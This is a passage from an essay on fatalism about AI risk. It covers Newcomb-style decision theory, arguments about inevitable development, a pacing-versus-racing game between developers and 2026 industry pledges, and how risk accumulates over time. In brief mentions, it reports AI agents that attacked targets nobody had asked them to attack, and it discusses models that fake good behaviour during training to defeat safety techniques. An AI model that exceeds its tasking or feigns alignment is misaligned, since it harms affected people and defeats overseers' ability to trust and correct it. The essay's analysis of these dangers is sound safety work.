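So far, the work has caused the two-point difference. Suppose instead that some societies are cautious and others reckless. Cautious societies are more likely to survive advanced AI and contain more people who want to work on safety, but the work itself achieves nothing. If the researcher doesn't know which kind of society she lives in, her decision to work is slight evidence that it is a cautious one. The probability of catastrophe might still be 0.30 given that she works and 0.32 given that she rests, even though her work causes none of the difference.

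The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains £1,000, and an opaque box contains either £1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted you would take both. Whatever is in the opaque box, taking both gives you £1,000 more. But the people who get the million are nearly always those who take only the opaque box.

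Crooked Timber's *Max Weber's Newcomb problem* (2012) compares this with the sociologist Max Weber's account of the Calvinists, who believed that God had already decided who would be saved and that nothing they did could change it. *The Puritans would one-box* quotes the obvious question, "why not sit back and wait for the inevitable?" But Calvinists also believed that the saved tend to work hard and live thriftily, so an idle life would be a sign of damnation, though not its cause.

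Here "the states do not depend on the act" has two meanings, and a decision theory has to choose between them. In evidential decision theory, dominance applies only if each state has the same probability given either act. That condition fails here, so the theory weights each result by its probability given the act. Work comes to 69 and rest to 68, as in the ordinary case. Jeffrey's system works this way. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey originally wanted to handle states that depend on acts without using causal concepts.

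In causal decision theory, dominance reasoning requires only that the act have no influence on the states. The researcher doesn't influence what kind of society she lives in, so dominance applies and she should rest. If she started out equally likely to work or rest, her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.31 whichever she does. Rest is then worth 69 and work 68, which reverses the ranking from evidential decision theory.

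The best argument for evidential decision theory is that people who follow its advice do well. With a 95% reliable predictor, someone who takes only the opaque box can expect £950,000, while someone who takes both can expect £51,000. If the aim is to get as much money as possible, it seems perverse to choose like the people who almost always leave with £1,000. A Calvinist might similarly reason that if every idle person so far has gone to hell, it would be rash to expect to be the exception.

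Causal decision theorists answer that the people who took both boxes could never have won the million. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares them with dark-haired people who must press a button matching their hair colour. Those who press "blonde" get a million and those who press "dark" get a thousand, but the dark-haired people did nothing wrong.

The best argument for taking both boxes is that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted you to do well would tell you to take both, whatever she saw. You already know her advice, so you may as well follow it. Likewise, a friend who knew whether the researcher's society was cautious or reckless would advise her to rest in either case. A follower of evidential decision theory would even pay the predictor £500 not to reveal what is in the opaque box, because she would take both boxes once she knew, and until then she treats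 the prospect of taking both as a sign that the box is empty.

Some evidential theorists think causal decision theory relies on a notion we should do without. Arif Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), defends the evidential side and calls causality "a pointless superstition". Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that causal theorists need only ask what would be the case if we chose each option, but admits that they may need a causal notion to say which facts to hold fixed when answering. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks Newcomb cases support the causal theory, some of Ahmed's cases support the evidential one, and we need a new account to get them all right.

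In a passage that Fusco (2024) quotes, Lewis thought each side finds a different kind of conditional sentence convincing. In the imagined society, "if I work on safety, humanity will probably survive" could be a good prediction, while "if I rested, humanity would be less likely to survive" is false. The second sentence is the relevant one for judging whether effort is futile. An evidential theorist who recommends work here still agrees that it achieves nothing, and recommends it only because doing it would be good news.

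People sometimes act to get good news. *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984) reports an experiment in which 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Those who had heard that a healthy heart goes with greater tolerance after exercise kept their arms in about 12 seconds longer the second time. Those who had heard the opposite took them out about 8 seconds sooner. Neither change could make their hearts healthier. Some of the students may just have wanted to impress the experimenters, however.

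Evidential theorists have a reply that would remove much of the conflict. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. If so, quitting would not prevent cancer, yet evidential decision theory seems to recommend it. Its defenders answer that a smoker who feels the desire already has the evidence about the gene, and smoking adds nothing to it. Similarly, a researcher who notices that she wants to work on safety already knows whatever this shows about her society. Working would not be further evidence of survival, so both theories would recommend rest. The reply fails only if the common cause fixes her decision and all her reasoning about it, as God's decree might do for a strict Calvinist.

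### What would have to be true of AI

AI risk would be a case of this kind only if safety work had too little effect to justify the effort, yet choosing to do it were still good evidence of survival. That evidence would have to go beyond what the person already knew about their own motives and society. With the values used here, it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. It is hard to think of a hidden cause that would meet these conditions.

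The cases also differ in timing. The predictor filled the box before anyone chose, and God chose the saved before they were born. An AI catastrophe would lie in the future, and work done now can affect it in ordinary ways, such as by finding a dangerous flaw before a company releases a system. These effects may turn out to be weak, but people can investigate that.

More realistically, part of the two-point difference might come from the work and part from the kind of society in which people do such work. If the work accounts for 1.2 points, causal decision theory still recommends it, because that gain exceeds the 1 point lost by doing it. If the work accounts for only 0.8, the two theories recommend different choices.

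The causal and evidential views could also disagree about people who think alike. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two prisoners who reason identically must each decide whether to cooperate, and each one's choice is evidence of the other's without influencing it. Similarly, if a thousand like-minded researchers could together lower the risk by two points, each would contribute 0.002 of a point. That share is worth 0.002 to a researcher, far less than the 1 she gives up by working, so on the causal view she should rest. On the evidential view, she should work if she is nearly certain that the others will decide as she does, because her decision to work is then evidence that the risk will fall by the full two points.

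## The claim that someone will build it anyway

Some people who believe that AI's course is fixed support the belief with evidence from the history of technology. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the bottom. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job in the economy. Their argument has three premises:

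1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so inventions come in a roughly fixed order, and somebody usually makes each one soon after it becomes possible.
2. When a technology gives its users a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage, efforts to prevent it fail.
3. AI that replaces workers will have such an advantage over AI that merely assists them.

They conclude that someone will build AI that can do every job, and Mechanize can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. Unlike the lazy argument, this one gives reasons to think the outcome would be the same even if a particular developer held back. If the premises are true, full automation is overdetermined.

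Barnett and colleagues, however, think full automation would be good, because it would bring medical cures and great wealth, and they want it sooner. A pessimist who borrows their argument has to add that full automation leads to disaster however it comes about, and nothing in the essay's evidence supports that. Mechanize also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. That interest is a good reason to check the premises, but not to reject them.

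### Independent invention

The evidence for the first premise is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. In a recent case, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like it became available around 2020.

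These cases are good evidence that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. If Bell had never been born, we would still have telephones. But in these cases the other inventors kept trying, so they don't show what happens when most inventors stop, for example because governments forbid the work. We also can't learn from a list of inventions how many possible inventions nobody made.

Isolated societies are a better test. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when they met in 1519, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency and tax officials. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies to Mechanize premise by premise in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs knew about the wheel but used it only on children's toys. Some historians explain this by the Aztecs' lack of suitable draft animals. Drago answers that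 people could have pushed carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. He adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states of their own.

The Aztecs did without carts, which is enough to refute the claim that every society invents the same things in the same order. It is weaker evidence against the claim that if one company doesn't build something, a competitor will. The Aztecs could manage without carts partly because none of their neighbours had any, but if an AI company ignored a useful advance, a rival would soon be selling it.

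The LessWrong essay *Human agency at stake* discusses another critic of determinism, who holds that technological paths diverge and that history follows a power law, which would mean that some people's acts matter far more than others'. The essay objects that this attributes history to the will of the powerful and neglects impersonal forces. It defends the view that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. The objection is worth taking seriously even if the critic is right, because most people might still be unable to change a future that a few executives could steer.

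### Technologies that people tried to stop

Opponents of nuclear power nearly ended it in the United States, but Barnett and colleagues think this was easy because coal and gas could do the same job. They consider nuclear weapons a better comparison for AI, since nothing else could replace them and many countries built them despite efforts to stop proliferation. They also describe how Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century but smugglers took the designs abroad, and how American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They accept that human cloning is an exception so far, but cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation.

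Drago complains that this theory can't be proved wrong, because its defenders can say that any technology people develop offered a decisive advantage and any technology they don't develop didn't. The complaint is fair about cloning, since another century without clones wouldn't disprove the theory. But Barnett and colleagues could answer it by listing the decisive technologies in advance, and almost anybody would put AI near the top of the list. The second premise is too vague to be a law of history, but it may still be true of AI.

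The examples also give the claim only mixed support. Most countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had built. Encryption software spread because anyone could copy it, but training a leading AI model takes data centres full of specialised chips, which governments can find and restrict much more easily than software. Thieves could still copy a finished model.

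Drago's main counterexample is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for it long before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. Similarly, MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the electric motors in household refrigerators to the power industry's influence over consumers, since gas refrigerators were also possible. In both examples, people chose between technologies that do roughly the same job, which Barnett and colleagues already concede is possible. The examples support Drago's argument only if AI that assists workers could compete with AI that replaces them.

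The third premise denies this. Barnett and colleagues compare two ways to improve room cleaning. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any workers. Drago replies that tools for human workers could stay competitive for a long time by making up for the weaknesses of automated systems, and that people would pay a lot to keep earning a living. He concedes that this opportunity may not last, since people who have already lost their jobs would have little money to spend on such tools. Neither side has much evidence about the long run. Since Drago wrote, AI companies have automated more of their own research, which fits Mechanize's forecast better than his.

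Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects more generally that complete technological determinism leaves out agency, including the possibility that people will become better at acting together. Humanity isn't very coordinated now, but a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose its path through the possible technologies. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, calls the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". Coordination is the right focus because Barnett and colleagues' argument depends on developers failing to agree. But it will help only if people learn to coordinate before the technology arrives.

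### Arrival, timing and control

Even if all three premises are true, they don't determine when or how safely full automation will arrive, or who will control it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, and deny only that people can forgo it entirely.

This concession matters a great deal for catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He also says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. The value of a delay therefore depends on when it happens. Someone who agrees with every premise of the Mechanize essay could still have a strong reason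 to support a slowdown now.

Drago says that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it. He compares Mechanize with Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one. But a person can be sure that something will come and still want it to come sooner. Even so, by trying to hire engineers, Mechanize concedes that engineers affect how soon its goal is reached, so they may be able to delay it by not joining.

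### If I refuse, another will do it

The usual reply is that somebody else would take the job. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", and one of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical or biological weapons. People often confuse this excuse with another, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered the second with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go hungry. Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, just as if he had stolen one villager's whole meal.

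So a small contribution still counts. A contribution that someone else would have made is different, because removing it may leave the total unchanged. How much changes depends on the substitute. Suppose an engineer's work would bring a dangerous AI system forward by 10 days, and the next-best candidate's would bring it forward by 8. If the company is certain to hire that candidate, her refusal delays the system by 2 days. If there is a 30% chance that the job stays empty, the expected delay is

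0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 days.

Her refusal leaves the date unchanged only if the company is sure to find someone just as good, just as quickly. Refusing could even bring the date forward. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research. He hears that a keener man will get the job if he declines, so refusing would speed up the weapons' development.

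If the candidate who replaces her leaves a rival AI company, that company has to find a substitute too. The chain ends when someone enters from another field or a job stays empty. A person can therefore be easy for one company to replace but hard for the industry to replace. Drago thinks good AI researchers are extremely scarce, and mentions that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and reportedly added another half a billion when he refused. This scarcity makes refusal more effective, though the effect shrinks as AI systems take over more of the research.

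A resignation can also warn the public, and hiring a replacement doesn't undo that. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company could hire another researcher to do his work, but his warning had already reached the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz regards this as one of the main benefits of quitting, and in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) he thinks it is obvious that resignations work when people also raise the alarm. It's hard to say how much difference they made, since many other things were pushing the industry and the public in the same direction.

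The same reasoning applies to whole companies. Suppose the leading company would build a dangerous system in 12 months, its nearest rival in 15 and the next in 18. If the leader stops, the system arrives 3 months later, or 6 months later if the second company stops too. These delays would be shorter if the rivals hired the leader's staff and won its customers, and longer if the rivals had been relying on its discoveries. In *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post that Mechanize sponsored, the economist Decker (2026) argues that if the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He wants careful companies to be far enough ahead that they can take time for safety. On this view, stopping could do more harm than good, because the system might arrive a little later but be built by a less careful company.

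In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes a difference, since he would have died anyway, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If several companies would each build the same dangerous system, none of them can excuse itself by pointing to the others. But Parfit's principle is about whether an act is wrong, not whether one company would save anyone by stopping alone. Two companies that accept it would still need a way to stop together.

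### A game of pacing and racing

Suppose two developers each choose either to pace themselves so that safety work can keep up, or to race. The invented figures below show how good each outcome is for one of them.

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability one side assigns to the other pacing. Pacing then has an expected value of 4*p*, and racing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pacing is better if *p* is above 2/3. For example, pacing is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7 when *p* is 70%, but pacing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6 when *p* is 60%.

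Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Both developers would rather pace together than race together, but each will do what it is confident the other will do, so whichever outcome they both expect will happen. Unlike the forecast about the boxer Hegesarchus, a forecast of an AI race could come true because people act on it, so in this game, telling developers that nobody can stop the race makes it harder to stop.

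If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better whether the other developer paces (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). This dominance reasoning is sound as long as neither choice influences the other. A developer should therefore race whatever it believes about the other, so more optimism wouldn't prevent the race. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

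How dangerous AI is partly determines which game a developer is in. Suppose winning the race alone is worth 10 if the developer keeps control of its system and nothing if it doesn't. A developer that gives itself a 30% chance of keeping control should value racing alone at 3, and one that gives itself a 50% chance should value it at 5. People who think alignment is very hard will therefore tend to see a stag hunt, while more confident people see a prisoner's dilemma. Convincing a developer of the danger might change its choice even if it learned nothing new about its rival.

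Laws can also change the payoffs. Suppose racing alone has a payoff of 5, but regulators impose a penalty that lowers the payoff from racing by 1.5. Pacing is then better if the other developer paces with probability above 1/2. If the penalty is greater than 2, pacing is better whatever the other developer does.

A third possibility is to pace first and see whether the other developer follows. Irving (2026) defends a pause of this kind in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposing that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others do not follow. Suppose the game has ten rounds and both developers are racing. One of them paces in the first round and gets 0 instead of 2. If the other then joins it, the first gets 2 more than it would from racing in each of the remaining nine rounds, or 18 more in all. If the other does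 not, the first goes back to racing and has lost only 2. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the other follows is above 1/9, or about 11%.

This threshold is much lower than 2/3 because one developer's pause can influence what the other does. Even if racing alone is worth 5, the other developer has a reason to keep pacing as long as it expects the first to respond to cheating by racing again. It would gain 1 in the round when it cheated and lose 2 in every later round. But this works only if cheating is visible and one round's lead isn't enough to win. If a developer could use a lead of a few months to build something nobody could catch up with, there might be no later rounds in which to punish it.

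Companies find it harder to trust their rivals when there are more of them. If a company has five rivals that decide independently, and it needs a 2/3 chance that all of them will pace themselves, it must be about 92% confident in each one. A public agreement can help because it makes the rivals' decisions less independent.

### Promises to pace in 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models, alone if necessary, if safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" held this against it. Dropping the promise makes sense in either game for a company that expects its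 rivals to race, since pacing alone has a payoff of 0. It also gave those rivals less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic.

On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

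His plan had three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, the second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was for governments to coordinate globally. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step alone. That fits the game well, because evaluators inside a company can tell its rivals whether it is really pacing, and they don't slow the company down much if the rivals race.

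Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed within hours. He suspects that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls such agreement rare but notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. The agreement refutes the idea that no leading developer would consider slowing down. It is weaker evidence that any of them will, because a developer that intends to race also benefits from persuading the others to slow down.

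On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving it legal force. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* summarizes the White House's terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Audits could make cheating easier to detect, but because the accord is voluntary, it imposes no penalty for racing.

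In October the argument turned to whether companies should stop alone. The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, opposes the idea that they must "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that care most about alignment to be as far ahead as possible, then pause together and use their lead for safety research before the others catch up. He thinks stopping now would sacrifice this fallback for little or no extra chance of a global pause.

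Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that in practice this fallback means accelerating. Its supporters believe they are the good side and so must get to powerful AI first, but their opponents can believe the same, and if everyone acts on that belief, everyone races. Alexander replied, in a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that he favours win-win bargains and has always put a mutual pause first. So he and Buterin disagree mainly about what to do while no bargain exists. Buterin is right that building up a lead gives rivals a reason to race, but this doesn't show that a careful company would do better by dropping out. Irving's conditional pause avoids part of the dispute, since a company that tried it would return to the race if the pause failed.

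### The China objection

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei gives this as one reason he considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down only as far as America's lead allows, protect that lead with export controls on chips, and seek coordination with China on safety.

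Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the lead is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. This is Irving's strategy applied to countries, and it fails if the pause uses up the lead before anyone learns whether China will follow.

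The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. The online author josefely argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. They could both be right, because in the stag hunt, slowing down together is the best result and slowing down alone is the worst. Each country needs a way to verify that the other is slowing down, and much of josefely's essay is about methods for doing that.

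The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. The forecast that China will race anyway has therefore not yet been tested, because the United States has not offered to limit the pace of its AI development if China does the same. Refusing to negotiate could also help make the forecast true, if Chinese leaders conclude from it that America intends to race.

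On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would, on its own, wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if six more generations of models led to disaster, the waits would add up to 84 days. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not its competitors do the same.

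If a rival would take Anthropic's place within weeks and be less careful, a longer wait might bring only a small delay and a higher risk. Häggström's principle is demanding because Anthropic would have to show that its rivals are that close and that much less careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a company can lead others to copy its good practices, but objects that racing to the front also leads them to race. He also agrees that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

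Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors didn't seem to think a little restraint would ruin the company. The delay shows that competition doesn't make every unilateral slowdown impossible. But it is poor evidence that any company would accept the years of delay Lifland thinks necessary, because the disadvantage of falling behind grows with every month the others keep going.

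## The claim that some failure must come eventually

Even if companies and governments learned to slow down together, some people would still expect a catastrophe. They argue that no safeguard is perfect and humanity will have to live with powerful AI for a very long time, so the safeguards will eventually fail to prevent one. They can accept that safety work reduces every particular danger, but they think this only postpones the catastrophe.

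### Risk that builds up over the years

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% every year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for a century and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand years. This chance approaches zero as *n* grows, so catastrophe is certain in the long run.

Catastrophe is not inevitable just because some risk always remains. Suppose the risk starts at 1% a year and falls by a tenth each year. The yearly risks are then 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 10%. Humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving forever, although no year is completely safe. In general, if no single year is certain to bring disaster, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum.

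| Yearly risk | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | 0 |
| Starts at 1%, falls by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The same, but never below 0.01% | 90% | 82% | 33% | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 91% | 0 |

In the last row, the risk is 1% in year one, 0.5% in year two, 0.33% in year three and so on. These yearly risks fall too slowly for their sum to be finite, so catastrophe is certain eventually. But the chance of survival doesn't drop to one half for about 10³⁰ years, long after the last stars have burnt out. A catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually can therefore be too far away to affect what anyone should do now.

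The argument therefore works only if the risk stays high enough for long enough. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) give several reasons to expect this over a few thousand years. At a constant risk, a 90% chance of lasting 3,000 years requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 28,000. They call the need for such extreme reliability the Perfection Barrier. They doubt that people can meet it because most safeguards depend on something fallible, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch. They call this dependence bottlenecking. If it keeps the risk from falling below some level, the third row of the table applies.

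People who think some failure must come eventually don't expect better AI to prevent it, because they think safety won't advance in step with danger. Each new capability may bring a period in which the old safeguards don't work, and enough of these periods would add up to a high probability of destruction. They also doubt that developers would ever stop at a safe system, since its safety would encourage them to build a more powerful one.

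These are good reasons to expect the risk to persist while developers keep building more powerful systems, but weaker reasons to expect it to persist for thousands of years, because development might stop. *AI Survival Stories* discusses two things that could stop it, a scientific barrier and a worldwide ban, though it points out that no accident has yet led people to hold back a technology for a thousand years. Progress might also level off after AI has become powerful enough to be dangerous, and then new capabilities, each with its own dangerous period, would stop appearing.

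The calculation with a constant 1% also assumes that we know the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI is stable and carries no risk, and a 50% chance that it carries a 2% risk every year. The risk in the first year is still 1%, but the chance of surviving a century is 57% instead of 37%, and the chance of survival never falls below 50% over any period. Applying the same 1% every year ignores that a century without disaster would be evidence of safety.

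The philosopher Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment* (2025), objects that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne haven't shown that very powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. The three reply in *Responses to Critics* that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only to give reasons for thinking success less likely, which is a sensible position but not a fatalist one.

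Even if fatalists are right that a catastrophe must come eventually, that is not an argument against safety work, which can delay the catastrophe as medicine delays death. Halving a constant risk of 1% a year raises the chance of surviving a century from 37% to 61% and doubles the average wait for the catastrophe from 100 years to 200.

### Hurdles and layers

Another reason people despair is that many things have to go right. Suppose humanity survives only if three conditions hold: researchers find a way to align powerful AI in time, every leading developer uses it, and nobody steals a model and strips out the safeguards. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is 12.5%.

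A researcher who raises the chance of clearing the alignment hurdle from 50% to 60% raises the chance of survival from 12.5% to 15%. That is a gain of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 10 if the other two hurdles were certain to be cleared. The other hurdles therefore reduce the value of her work by three quarters, but they would reduce it to zero only if one of them were impossible to clear.

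Progress on one hurdle makes progress on the others more valuable. If someone else then raises the chance for the second hurdle to 60%, the chance of survival rises by another 3 points, and doing the same for the third adds 3.6. Together, the three improvements add 9.1 points. It also matters which hurdle people work on. If the chances were 90%, 50% and 10%, the chance of survival would be 4.5%. Adding ten points to the weakest hurdle would double that to 9%, while adding ten to the strongest would raise it only to 5%.

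Real hurdles are unlikely to be independent. A civilisation that solves alignment in time is probably better than average at getting companies to use the solution. Suppose humanity is equally likely to turn out competent or incompetent, and clears each of three hurdles with probability 80% if competent and 20% if not. Each hurdle still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of clearing all three is 26%, almost all of it from the competent futures. If the hurdles were independent, it would be 12.5%.

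This changes which work is most useful. Raising the chance of clearing one hurdle by 10 points in both kinds of future adds 3.4 points to the chance of survival. A measure that made humanity 60% likely to be competent would raise the chance of clearing each hurdle by only 6 points, but would add 5 points to the chance of survival because it helps with all three. Extra time before dangerous systems arrive might also help with all three, since researchers, companies and governments could all use it.

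Some measures help with one hurdle and make another harder. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties. This could keep the models away from people who would misuse them, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands. If there were three independent hurdles, each with a 50% chance of being cleared, a measure that raised one chance to 60% and lowered another to 40% would slightly reduce the chance of survival, from 12.5% to 12%.

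A long list of hurdles can also mislead. Ten hurdles with a 90% chance each give only a 35% chance of success, and a person who is reluctant to write down any number above 90% can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky, though among the most pessimistic forecasters of AI, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through and gave him a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win. Six stages at 50% each would give 1.6%. The mistake is to judge each stage as things look today, instead of estimating the chance of passing it given that all the earlier ones have gone well. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that by late March prediction markets gave Trump 75%, which implies something like a 90% chance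 of getting through the convention if he had enough delegates, a figure that would have sounded overconfident on its own.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, by the online author TFD, describes the opposite mistake, in which someone lists many ways for an event to happen and slightly overestimates the probability of each. If ten separate routes to disaster each have a probability of 2%, the total is 20%, but someone who estimates each at 5% will get 50%.

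More depends on whether humanity must clear every hurdle to survive or needs only one protection to hold. *AI Survival Stories* describes four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough: science never produces extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy us, or people can detect and disable systems whose goals would. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%. If humanity instead had to clear four hurdles, each with a 50% chance, 6.25% would be the probability of survival.

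How much optimism the layers justify depends on how likely each one is to work. If each has a 10% chance, the probability of doom is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, adds that this method tends to overestimate doom, because the list leaves out any way of surviving that nobody thought of. For instance, many powerful AI systems might hold each other in check. Listing the routes to disaster instead tends to underestimate doom, so Dung would use the first method to set an upper limit and the second to set a lower one.

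Correlation helps when humanity has to clear several hurdles, but it makes several layers of protection less reliable. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 10%. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the probability is still 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

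Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. The techniques that are easy to use today, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, a model that learned early in training to fake good behaviour might defeat every one of them. Two other techniques complement each other better. One has AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the other finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. The only condition that clearly threatens both is that a model might behave well in training and dangerously elsewhere. They reached these conclusions by reasoning, not experiment, and call them exploratory. But if they are roughly right, adding more of the same safeguards reduces risk less than it seems to, and adding a less reliable technique with different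 weaknesses may reduce it more.

Most real situations mix the two structures. A ban is one layer, but it has its own hurdles, because it works only if several countries agree to it and enforce it. Anyone who claims that failure is nearly certain because so much has to go right should therefore say which steps are necessary and which have substitutes.

### The doomed climber

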